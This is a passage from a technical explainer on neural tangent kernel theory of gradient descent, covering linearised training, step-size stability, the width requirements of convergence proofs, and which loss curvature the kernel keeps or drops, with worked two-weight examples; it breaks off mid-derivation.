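# Linearised training dynamics and missing curvature: what neural tangent kernel analysis can and cannot explain about gradient descent

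## What does it mean to follow training through a network's predictions?

The neural tangent kernel is a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes a neural network's predictions on the others. Researchers use it to study gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, by tracking the network's outputs instead of its weights. In very wide networks the matrix hardly changes during training, so the outputs follow a system of linear equations that can be solved exactly. From 2018 on, several groups used this fact to prove that gradient descent drives the training error of such networks to zero, although optimisation theory offers few guarantees for problems of this kind.

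### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Stack them into one long vector w. For n training inputs the network returns n predictions u = (u_1, ..., u_n), one number per input to keep things simple, and each prediction has a target y_i. The errors form the residual r = u - y. Squared loss adds up their squares,

L = (1/2)(r_1² + ... + r_n²),

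and equals zero only when the network reproduces every target.

Gradient descent lowers L in small moves. The gradient ∇L collects the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points uphill, so each step subtracts a multiple of it:

w(k+1) = w(k) - eta ∇L(w(k)).

The number eta is the step size, or learning rate. As eta shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a continuous path called gradient flow, which satisfies dw/dt = -∇L(w). In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from small random batches of examples, but the theory is usually worked out for the full gradient, and often for gradient flow.

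The gradient gives the slope of the loss L at one point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes the curvature, or how the slope changes around that point. The loss bends upwards along eigenvectors of the Hessian with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. A smooth loss is convex if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere, and every point with zero slope on a convex loss is a global minimum.

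Neural network losses are not convex, as an example with two weights shows. A toy network with weights a and b, a single prediction u = ab and a single target of 1 has the loss L = (1/2)(ab - 1)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, but the loss is 1/2, above its minimum of 0. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and -1, so the point is a saddle, and gradient descent started exactly on it would never move.

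As a function of the prediction u, however, the same loss is (1/2)(u - 1)², a parabola. All the difficulty comes from the map from weights to predictions. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, based their method on this contrast between a cost that is convex in the network's outputs and, in general, highly non-convex in its weights. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, tracked each prediction separately for a similar reason, since they considered the path of the weights very difficult to analyse directly.

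### The prediction equation

Under gradient flow the weights move, and the predictions move with them. By the chain rule, the speed of prediction i is

du_i/dt = ∇u_i · dw/dt = -∇u_i · ∇L.

For squared loss, each example contributes its residual times the gradient of its prediction, so ∇L = r_1 ∇u_1 + ... + r_n ∇u_n. Substituting this gives

du_i/dt = -[(∇u_i · ∇u_1) r_1 + ... + (∇u_i · ∇u_n) r_n].

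Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose i-th row is ∇u_i. The dot products in the last line are the entries of the n-by-n matrix K = J J^T. This is the neural tangent kernel, and with it the n equations collapse into one:

du/dt = -K(t)(u - y).

The entry K_ij measures how far examples i and j pull the weights in a common direction. If it is large and positive, an error on example j moves prediction i strongly; if it is zero, example j has no direct effect on prediction i. (Jacot and colleagues gave the kernel its name. Other authors write it as H, G or a capital theta.)

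The derivation is exact for any differentiable network of any width, at any distance from the starting point, as long as training follows gradient flow. For a loss other than squared loss, the gradient of that loss with respect to the predictions replaces u - y. Rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), have a kink at zero, so networks built from them need a convention for the slope there, and Du and colleagues adopt one.

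Solving the equation for u requires knowing K at every moment, but K depends on the weights and changes as they do. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the obstacles: the kernel is a sum over every parameter, of which the strongest networks have trillions; it changes along the training path; and it is random because the starting weights are. In *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) write a second equation for the change in K. It contains a new quantity that combines first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights. In general, that quantity needs an equation of its own, so the system does not close.

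For the two-weight network, the kernel is a single number, K = a² + b². If training starts at a = b = 0.5, the prediction is 0.25 and K is 0.5. Gradient flow takes both weights to 1, where the prediction is correct and K is 2, four times its starting value.

### Freezing the kernel

Linearisation enters only now, when K(t) gives way to its starting value K(0). The substitution amounts to training a different model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights:

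u_lin(w) = u(w(0)) + J(0)(w - w(0)).

This linearised model is a straight-line function of the weights, though it can still be a very curved function of the inputs. Its Jacobian is J(0) wherever the weights go, so its kernel never changes. The prediction equation becomes a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and its solution is

u(t) = y + exp(-K(0)t)(u(0) - y).

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula, along with matching ones for the weights and for inputs outside the training set. Anyone with the starting outputs and the starting kernel can compute the linearised model's whole training history without running gradient descent.

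The matrix exponential is easiest to read one eigenvector at a time. Because K(0) is symmetric and has the form J J^T, it has n perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_1, ..., v_n with eigenvalues lambda_i that are never negative. Split the initial error along them, and each part decays on its own:

r(t) = sum over i of exp(-lambda_i t)(v_i · r(0)) v_i.

The error shrinks faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues and does not shrink at all along those with eigenvalue zero. If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, the whole error goes to zero at least at the rate set by that eigenvalue, and the convergence proofs rely on this.

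Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on a batch of 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network with hidden layers 10,000 neurons wide. The eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, and the first eigenvector was almost constant across the images. If the kernel is frozen, training therefore removes the error that all the digits share about 42 times as fast as it removes the next component.

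The same split explains why networks fit correctly labelled data faster than data with random labels. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied wide networks whose initial predictions are close to zero, so the initial error is roughly the label vector with its sign reversed. In two-class subsets of both MNIST and the image dataset CIFAR, the true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. They also built labels that lay entirely along the bottom eigenvector, and training on these was slower than on random labels, as the formula predicts.

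The two-weight network allows an exact comparison between true and linearised training. From a = b = 0.5, the true prediction under gradient flow is 1/(1 + 3 exp(-2t)) and the linearised one is 1 - 0.75 exp(-t/2). At time 0.1 they are 0.289 and 0.287. By time 2 the true prediction has reached 0.948 and the linearised one only 0.724, because linearisation keeps the kernel fixed at its initial value while the true kernel grows. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, note that the two paths are generally close at the beginning of training. They reserve the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the paths stay close until training stops.

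Widening a network is one way to keep its kernel nearly constant. Jacot and colleagues chose a target that differed from the network's initial function by a multiple of a single eigenvector of the kernel. If the kernel stayed constant, the outputs should move to this target in a straight line. The experiment used widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider the network, the less its outputs strayed from the line. The narrower networks also seemed to converge faster. Jacot and colleagues suggest this may be because the kernel grows during training, as it does in the two-weight example.

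### Finite steps and the stability threshold

Gradient flow is an idealisation, and a computer takes steps of finite size. For the linearised model the change is easy to work out. One step moves the weights by -eta J^T r, which moves the predictions by J times that amount, so

r(k+1) = (I - eta K) r(k),

where I is the identity matrix and K is the frozen kernel. Each step multiplies the error along eigenvector v_i by 1 - eta lambda_i. That part shrinks if the factor lies strictly between -1 and 1, which for a positive eigenvalue means lambda_i < 2/eta. Above this value the factor is below -1: every step overshoots the target by more than the error it set out to correct, so the error changes sign and grows. The value 2/eta is the stability threshold.

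*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) derives the same threshold by following the weights instead of the predictions. On a one-dimensional quadratic loss with second derivative c, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 - eta c. On a quadratic loss in many dimensions, the same happens separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/eta. The two derivations agree because the squared loss of a linearised model is quadratic in the weights, and its Hessian has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K.

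Suppose the gradients of two training examples each have squared length 5.05 and their dot product is 4.95, so they point in nearly the same direction. The kernel then has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. The eigenvalue 10 corresponds to the error the two examples share, and 0.1 corresponds to the difference between their errors. Both predictions start at 0, and the targets are 1 and 0.

| Step size | Threshold 2/eta | Factor per step, eigenvalue 10 | Factor per step, eigenvalue 0.1 | Predictions after 100 steps |
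|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| 0.19 | 10.5 | -0.9 | 0.981 | 0.93 and 0.07 |
| 0.21 | 9.5 | -1.1 | 0.979 | both near -6,890 |

At step size 0.1, a single step removes the common error and puts both predictions close to 0.5, the average of the targets. Learning to tell the two examples apart takes far longer, because the difference between their errors shrinks by only one per cent per step and needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial size. At 0.19, the difference needs only 241 steps. The predictions first swing up to about 0.95 and back down to about 0.1, but these swings die out. At 0.21, the difference shrinks slightly faster still, but the common error grows by ten per cent at every step, so training diverges. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, and the smallest determines how long training takes at that step size.

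The divergence at 0.21 can also go unnoticed for a while. If the common error began at a thousandth of the size of the difference, it would take 73 steps to reach the difference's initial size, and the loss would fall for much of that time.

Lee and colleagues' theorem on wide networks requires eta to be less than 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel, which is slightly stricter than the threshold. With eigenvalues of 0.1 and 10, the limit is about 0.198 instead of 0.2.

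For a real network the update rule for r is only approximate, even if K has barely moved. Bahri and colleagues expand one step of gradient descent in powers of eta. The first-order term is the kernel term. The next is

(eta²/2) ∇L^T H_i ∇L,

where H_i is the model Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of prediction i with respect to the weights. In the two-weight network, one step of size 0.1 from a = b = 0.5 should take the prediction from 0.25 to 0.2875 according to the kernel alone. It actually goes to 0.2889, and the second-order term supplies the difference.

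### What a frozen kernel leaves out

Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel at the start of training does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. Lee and colleagues extended this result from the function the network computes to its weights, showing that a sufficiently wide network trains like its own first-order Taylor expansion. They found that each weight moves by a vanishingly small amount, but there are so many weights that together they change the output as much as training requires. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places this behaviour at one end of a scale, with wide networks whose internal representations change substantially during training at the other.

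Recent surveys still treat the frozen kernel as a central tool. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says it gives exact training dynamics and provable convergence for networks with far more weights than data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it more cautiously, as one mathematically clean regime in which a huge non-convex network trains like ordinary least squares. *Pre-Strings Lectures* includes the complaint that, once the kernel is frozen, "nothing happening inside the network during training affects the evolution". Chizat and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they tested performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and they think lazy training is unlikely to explain the practical successes of neural networks.

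The real network and its linearised version differ in the model Hessian. In the real network, the Hessian drives the change in K under gradient flow and supplies the correction when steps are finite. In the linearised model it is zero, so both effects disappear, along with every feature of the loss surface that depends on it, including the saddle at a = b = 0. Freezing the kernel makes the problem solvable by removing some of its curvature. What exactly is lost, and can a proof that doesn't use this curvature explain why gradient descent succeeds on the original problem?

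## How does the convergence proof reach zero loss without measuring curvature?

If the kernel is fixed, the training error goes to zero whenever the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive. A real network's kernel changes during training, so a convergence proof has to show that this eigenvalue stays positive throughout. Du and colleagues showed this for a wide two-layer network of rectified linear units (ReLU), using only first derivatives of the predictions. Curvature enters their argument as an error term that they have to keep small.

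### The theorem

The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) [a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + ... + a_m max(0, w_m·x)].

The weight vector w_p of each neuron starts as a draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, and its output weight a_p is +1 or -1 with equal probability. Gradient descent on the squared loss changes only the vectors w_p. The training inputs all have length 1, no two of them are parallel, and the targets are bounded in absolute value by a constant.

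Let lambda_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel that an infinitely wide network of this kind has at the start, and let delta be the failure probability one is willing to accept. If the width m is at least of order n^6/(lambda_0^4 delta^3) and the step size eta is at most of order lambda_0/n², then with probability at least 1 - delta over the random starting weights, every step k satisfies

L(k) ≤ (1 - eta lambda_0/2)^k L(0).

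The loss therefore tends to zero exponentially fast. This holds for any targets, including random numbers. The guarantee covers only the training examples, not predictions on new inputs. Du and colleagues also prove a version for gradient flow in which both layers train, which requires a width larger by a logarithmic factor.

### A circular argument and how to close it

The gradient of prediction i with respect to w_p is a_p x_i/√m if neuron p is active on input i, meaning that w_p·x_i ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. The kernel entries are therefore

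K_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (share of neurons active on both inputs).

In an infinitely wide network, the share becomes a probability, (π - θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Every diagonal entry of the limiting matrix, K∞, is 1/2, so lambda_0 cannot exceed 1/2. It equals 1/2 when all the inputs are perpendicular.

lambda_0 is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. As a weight vector w varies, the gradient for input i jumps on or off where w crosses the plane perpendicular to x_i. Inputs that are not parallel have different planes, so no combination of the other gradients can cancel the jump. The gradients are therefore linearly independent, which makes K∞ invertible. But lambda_0 can still be tiny. Two inputs one degree apart give a lambda_0 of about 0.0029, and because the required width depends on the inverse fourth power of lambda_0, the theorem then requires nearly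 a billion times as many neurons as for two perpendicular inputs. One such pair in a large dataset is enough to make lambda_0 that small. In *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020) computed lambda_0 on growing samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it does not increase with n.

The kernel of a finite network is an average over m random neurons. Once m is of order (n²/lambda_0²) log(n/delta), K(0) lies within lambda_0/4 of K∞, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least three quarters of lambda_0.

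Next comes the effect of training on K. The kernel depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If a neuron moves by less than a distance R, it can switch on or off for input i only if w_p(0)·x_i started between -R and R. That number has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the probability is at most about 0.8R. Each kernel entry changes by at most 1.6R on average, and adding up all n² entries bounds the change in K by a multiple of n²R/delta, with probability at least 1 - delta. If no neuron travels farther than

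R = c delta lambda_0/n²

for a small constant c, the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above lambda_0/2.

A smallest eigenvalue above lambda_0/2 makes the error shrink. By the prediction equation,

d‖r‖²/dt = -2 r^T K r ≤ -lambda_0 ‖r‖²,

where ‖r‖ is the length of the residual vector. The squared error therefore falls at least as fast as exp(-lambda_0 t). Shrinking errors, in turn, keep the weights close to their start. No neuron moves faster than √(n/m) ‖r‖, and since ‖r‖ decays exponentially, the total distance a neuron can travel is at most

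D = 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(√m lambda_0).

(The published bound for gradient flow lacks the factor 2, which affects only the constants.)

The argument so far is circular. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive bound if the weights stay close to their initial values, the weights stay close if the error shrinks quickly, and the error shrinks quickly if the eigenvalue bound holds. Du and colleagues resolve this by making the network wide enough that D is smaller than R. Suppose some neuron did reach distance R from its start, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, every neuron was within R of its start, so the eigenvalue bound held and the error shrank exponentially. But then no neuron can have travelled farther than D, which is less than R. This contradicts the assumption, so no neuron ever reaches distance R.

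The sixth power of n comes from the condition D < R. Squaring both sides and solving for m gives a width of order n^5 ‖r(0)‖²/(lambda_0^4 delta²), and the initial squared error ‖r(0)‖² is of order n/delta.

### From gradient flow to finite steps

Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, so there may be no exact moment at which a neuron reaches distance R. The proof for finite steps uses induction instead. Suppose the claimed bound on the loss holds up to step k. Adding up the lengths of all steps up to and including the next one shows that no neuron moves more than 4√n ‖r(0)‖/(√m lambda_0). With enough width, this is below R, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is still bounded away from zero at step k. It remains to show that the next step shrinks the error by the claimed factor.

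Write Δu for the change in the predictions during that step. Then

‖r(k+1)‖² = ‖r(k)‖² + 2 r(k)·Δu + ‖Δu‖².

In the middle term the kernel contributes at most -eta lambda_0 ‖r(k)‖², which is the progress. Neurons that switch may undo some of it, by at most a multiple of eta n²R/delta times ‖r(k)‖². The last term is never negative, and it is at most eta² n² ‖r(k)‖². Altogether the squared error changes by a factor of at most

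1 - eta lambda_0 + C eta n²R/delta + eta² n²,

with C a constant that also absorbs a smaller term of the same kind. If R and eta are small enough, the two harmful terms use up no more than half of eta lambda_0. The factor is then at most 1 - eta lambda_0/2, and the induction can move on to the next step. The eta² n² term alone forces eta to be at most lambda_0/(2n²).

### Where the curvature hides

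Curvature first enters the proof, unmeasured, through the term ‖Δu‖². In a linearised model Δu equals -eta K r, so the size of this term depends on the largest eigenvalue of K, which also sets the stability threshold. Du and colleagues don't compute that eigenvalue. They replace it with n, which is an upper bound when inputs have length 1. This makes the theorem's step-size limit conservative. The eigenvalues of K∞ add up to n/2, so the corresponding linearised model is stable at any step size below 4/n, while the theorem's limit is at least 16n times smaller.

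For a network with smooth activations, the model Hessian H_i appears as soon as one writes out a single step. Moving the weights by -eta ∇L changes prediction i by exactly

-eta ∇L·∇u_i + ∫ (eta - s) ∇L^T H_i(w - s∇L) ∇L ds,

where s runs from 0 to eta. The first term is the kernel's contribution. If H_i hardly changes along the step, the integral is close to (eta²/2) ∇L^T H_i ∇L, the second-order term from the expansion by Bahri and colleagues. It measures how the prediction curves in the one direction in which the weights move.

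Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, treat this remainder as a perturbation. They write it as the change in the prediction's gradient over the step, multiplied by the loss gradient, and observe that it is proportional to eta². With a small enough step size, the vector of remainders for all n examples has length at most eta lambda_0 ‖r‖/8. They bound ‖Δu‖² by eta lambda_0 ‖r‖²/8. Putting these into the expansion of the squared error gives a factor of at most

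1 - eta lambda_0 + eta lambda_0/4 + eta lambda_0/8 = 1 - (5/8) eta lambda_0,

which is slightly better than the theorem requires.

A bound of this kind ignores the sign of the curvature. If every eigenvalue of H_i lies between -B and B, the remainder is at most (eta²/2) B ‖∇L‖² in absolute value. In the two-weight network u = ab, the model Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and -1, so B = 1. The earlier step from a = b = 0.5 had a remainder of +0.0014, which helped. With the same step size, a step from a = 0.5 and b = -0.5 has a remainder of -0.0039, which hinders. It moves the prediction from -0.25 to -0.1914, while the kernel term alone would take it to -0.1875. In both cases the bound equals the magnitude of the remainder.

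Continue from that second starting point and gradient descent runs straight into the saddle at a = b = 0. The kernel a² + b² falls to zero along the way, and it has to. For squared loss,

‖∇L‖² = r^T K r,

so the gradient cannot vanish while an error remains unless K has a zero eigenvalue. This is how the proof gets by without studying saddles. It keeps the path in a region where the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive, and no saddle with non-zero loss can lie there. (The resulting inequality between gradient and loss is the PL* condition.)

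As long as no neuron switches, the output of a two-layer ReLU network is exactly linear in the vectors w_p, so every second derivative that exists is zero and all the curvature is at the kinks. Du and colleagues therefore count the neuron-input pairs that start within R of a kink, instead of bounding a Hessian. With high probability, the count is at most a constant times mnR/delta, out of mn pairs. For the R that the proof uses, that is a share of order lambda_0/n², or less than about one pair in a million when n is 1,000, apart from constants. The proof then allows for the largest error that each of these pairs could cause, given that a ReLU's slope is at most 1, whether or not the pair switches and whether a switch would help or hurt.

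### How large the numbers are

For n = 1,000 training examples, the n^6 factor in the required width is 10^18, before any constants. Since lambda_0 is at most 1/2, dividing by its fourth power multiplies the width by at least 16, and a failure probability of one per cent multiplies it by another million. Under the same conditions, the step size can be at most 2.5 × 10^-7. With that step size, the theorem guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the loss after about 74 million steps. Du and colleagues used simple probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and they expected sharper ones to lower the required width.

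Du and colleagues drew 1,000 points uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, gave each a random Gaussian label, and ran 100 epochs of gradient descent with a fixed step size at several widths. In the wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of neuron-input pairs switched, and the weight vector that moved farthest ended up closer to its start. The proof gives reason to expect the last two trends. The theorem's rate does not depend on the width, but Du and colleagues think wider networks converge faster because a more stable kernel has a larger smallest eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues found that wider networks converged more slowly in their experiment, so the effect of width on speed probably depends on the set-up.

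Training worked in the experiment, but under conditions that the theorem does not cover. The theorem requires a layer of 10^18 neurons with 1,000 weights each, which would not fit on any computer. The step size was presumably far outside the theorem's range too. For random points like these, a rough calculation puts the largest eigenvalue of K∞ below 1.5, so at a step size of 2.5 × 10^-7 the loss would fall by less than 0.01 per cent in 100 steps.

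Researchers also disagree about the scale of the starting weights. Arora and colleagues restated the theorem for Gaussian weights with standard deviation kappa, and the required width then grows like 1/kappa². Kim and colleagues argue that the restated theorem fails if kappa shrinks as n grows. They reason that the initial output is then close to zero, and that the trained output must stay close to zero because the weights barely move. This objection looks mistaken because many tiny weight changes can add up to an ordinary-sized change in the output, as Lee and colleagues found. The circular argument above also works for small kappa if the network is wide enough.

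### Deeper networks

The deep-network paper by Du and colleagues covers networks with smooth activations, such as log(1 + exp(z)), and H hidden layers, all of which are trained. The full kernel is a sum of matrices, one per layer, none of which has negative eigenvalues. Leaving some of them out cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue, so it is enough to track the matrix for the last hidden layer.

Depth makes the rest of the proof harder, because a disturbance in an early layer passes through all the later ones. In a plain fully connected network, each layer can multiply the disturbance by a constant. The required width is then of order n^4/lambda_0^4 times a factor exponential in the depth H, where lambda_0 now belongs to the last hidden layer's kernel, and the permitted step size shrinks exponentially with H. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input, avoid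 this exponential dependence. If the corrections scale like 1/H, each layer multiplies the disturbance by only about 1 + 1/H, so the product over all H layers stays bounded. The required width then grows only polynomially with depth, which the paper summarises as n^4 H². The paper also cautions that the exponential factor comes from its analysis and may not be a property of plain networks, and it describes even the polynomial widths as "still very large".

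### How narrow can the network be?

Fitting n arbitrary numbers generally takes about n adjustable weights, so a two-layer network with d inputs needs at least about n/d neurons. Later proofs require widths much closer to this minimum, each under its own conditions.

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) reduced the required width to order n^4/d³ for ReLU networks in which only the first layer trains and the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) trains every layer and requires order n² for two-layer ReLU networks and n³ for deep ones. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) reached n^1.25 with both layers training on random batches. Its theorem requires a sufficiently small step size but gives no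 formula for it. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) requires a width above both n and (n/d)^4, for random inputs and arbitrary labels. When d is larger than n^0.75, slightly more than n neurons are enough.

Smooth activations allow smaller networks. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) proved convergence for two-layer networks with about n^1.5 weights. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) proved it for deep networks with about n weights between the last two hidden layers, so each layer can have as few as √n neurons.

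| Result | Network | Required size, up to constants and logarithms | n = 1,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, two-layer paper | ReLU, first layer trains | n^6 neurons | 10^18 |
| Du and colleagues, deep paper, one hidden layer | smooth, all layers train | n^4 neurons | 10^12 |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | ReLU, first layer trains | n^4/d³ neurons | 10^6 |
| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | ReLU, both layers train | n² neurons | 10^6 |
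| Razborov | ReLU, one or both layers train | the larger of n and (n/d)^4 neurons | 10,000 |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | ReLU, both layers train | n^1.25 neurons | about 5,600 |
| Song and colleagues | smooth, both layers train | n^1.5 weights | about 32,000 weights |
| Bombari and colleagues | smooth, deep, all layers train | n weights between two layers | 1,000 weights |

The last column is only a rough guide, since these papers make different assumptions about the data and logarithmic factors can be large. For example, the condition in Bombari and colleagues contains the eighth power of log n, about five million at n = 1,000. Their convergence theorem also needs an unusual starting point. They pair up neurons so that the initial output is exactly zero, and they multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n², or 10^12 in the example. Scaling up the output like this is a known way to force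 lazy training.

Step sizes have improved less clearly than widths. In 2022 Polaczyk and Cyranka knew of no explicit step size for ReLU networks larger than order 1/n², which they describe as far below what practitioners use. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) allows a step size that does not shrink with n, for a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. Comparing step sizes between papers requires care, because averaging the loss over the n examples instead of summing it allows steps n times as large for the same movement of the weights.

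Much smaller widths suffice for classification. The proof in Ji and Telgarsky's *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) requires a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log n, and it allows any constant step size up to 1. But a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, while zero squared loss requires every prediction to equal its target.

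For squared loss, Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent converges well outside the constant-kernel regime, possibly almost down to the minimum of n/d neurons, which is 10 in the example above. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove convergence without requiring the kernel to stay constant. For 1,000 random examples and a failure probability of one per cent, about 93 neurons are enough, but the inputs must have on the order of n², or a million, dimensions, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The proof covers only gradient flow, and each output weight must start at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector, which PyTorch's default settings almost never produce. Dana and colleagues still bound the squared gradient from below by a multiple of the loss, by showing that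 every example keeps at least one active neuron whose output weight has the right sign, however far the weights move.

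## Which part of the curvature does the kernel keep, and which does it drop?

The convergence proofs bound curvature without measuring it. K is defined using only first derivatives, but its largest eigenvalue limits the step size of the linearised model, just as the sharpness does on a quadratic loss. K must therefore contain some information about curvature, and differentiating the loss twice shows how much.

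### Two sources of curvature

The gradient of the squared loss is r_1 ∇u_1 + ... + r_n ∇u_n. Both factors in each product depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms per example. Differentiating r_i gives ∇u_i ∇u_i^T, because the target is constant, and differentiating ∇u_i gives the model Hessian H_i. Adding up over the examples,

∇²L = J^T J + (r_1 H_1 + ... + r_n H_n).

The first term is the Gauss-Newton part, named after a classical least-squares method that uses it in place of the full Hessian. The second is the residual part. Along a unit vector v in weight space, the curvature of the loss is

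‖Jv‖² + r_1 v^T H_1 v + ... + r_n v^T H_n v.

The term ‖Jv‖² is the squared speed at which the predictions change as the weights move along v, so it is never negative. The other terms describe how the predictions bend and can have either sign. If a prediction is too low and bends upwards along v, it approaches its target faster and faster, which lowers the curvature of the loss in that direction.

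*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that if every eigenvalue of every H_i lies between -B and B, the residual part changes the curvature along any direction by at most B(|r_1| + ... + |r_n|). Where the network reproduces every target, the residual part is zero and only J^T J remains. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses this to find flat directions around a trained network without computing second derivatives.

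### The curvature inside the kernel

J^T J has one row for each weight, while K = J J^T has one row for each training example. With a million weights and 1,000 examples, J^T J has 10^12 entries and K has 10^6, but the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

To see why, suppose that Kq = lambda q for some non-zero vector q and non-zero lambda. Multiplying both sides by J^T gives

J^T J (J^T q) = lambda (J^T q).

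So J^T q is an eigenvector of J^T J with the same eigenvalue. It is not the zero vector, because J times J^T q equals lambda q, which is not zero. The same argument with J and J^T swapped shows that every non-zero eigenvalue of J^T J is also an eigenvalue of K. J^T also maps perpendicular eigenvectors of K with non-zero eigenvalues to perpendicular eigenvectors of J^T J, so each non-zero eigenvalue occurs equally often in both matrices. The other eigenvalues of J^T J, at least 999,000 of them in this example, are zero.

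The kernel therefore contains some curvature information. K gives every non-zero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part, and at a point with zero loss these are all the non-zero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. It gives no information about the model Hessians at the same point.

The curvature in K is even enough to run a second-order method. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, replace the gradient step by

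w(k+1) = w(k) - J^T K^(-1) r,

which jumps straight to the nearest minimum of the model linearised at the current weights. They proved that for sufficiently wide two-layer networks the method converges quadratically, meaning that each error is at most proportional to the square of the one before. Applied to the two-weight network u = ab with target 1, starting from a = b = 0.5, it produces residuals of -0.75, 0.56, 0.051 and 0.0006. The first jump overshoots because the prediction bends upwards. The later ones linearise again at the new weights and correct the mistake.

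### Both parts in the two-weight network

For u = ab, the Jacobian is the single row (b, a), so K = a² + b². The Gauss-Newton part has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. The model Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the residual part only adds ab - 1 to each off-diagonal entry.

| Weights (a, b) | Residual | K | Eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton part | Eigenvalues of the loss Hessian |
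|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | -1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and -1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | -0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.75 and -0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 and 0 | 4.25 and 0 |

At (0.5, 0.5), gradient descent moves along the direction (1, 1). The Gauss-Newton curvature in this direction is 0.5, but the true curvature is -0.25, so the slope gets steeper as training proceeds instead of flattening out. In the perpendicular direction (1, -1), the Gauss-Newton curvature is zero, but the true curvature is 0.75, which is the sharpness at that point. The kernel therefore gives the wrong value and direction for the sharpness.

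At the origin the Gauss-Newton part vanishes together with K, and the saddle comes entirely from the residual part.

The minima form the curve ab = 1. The residual is zero there, so the sharpness equals K. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so the first minimum is stable for step sizes below 1 and the second for step sizes below about 0.47. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), but near (2, 0.5) a small error changes sign and grows by about 12.5 per cent each step.

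Under gradient flow, a² - b² never changes, so the starting point determines which minimum the weights reach. From (0.5, 0.5) they go to (1, 1), and K grows from 0.5 to 2. From about (1.94, 0) they go to (2, 0.5), and K grows only from 3.75 to 4.25. The model Hessian is the same in both cases, but the second path is shorter and starts with a much larger kernel.

### The landscape that linearisation leaves

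In the linearised model every H_i is zero, so the Hessian of its loss is J(0)^T J(0) at all weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex and has no strict saddles.

It has no bad local minima either. At a stationary point J(0)^T r = 0. Moving the weights by a vector d changes the residual to r + J(0)d, whose squared length is

‖r‖² + 2 r^T J(0)d + ‖J(0)d‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖J(0)d‖²,

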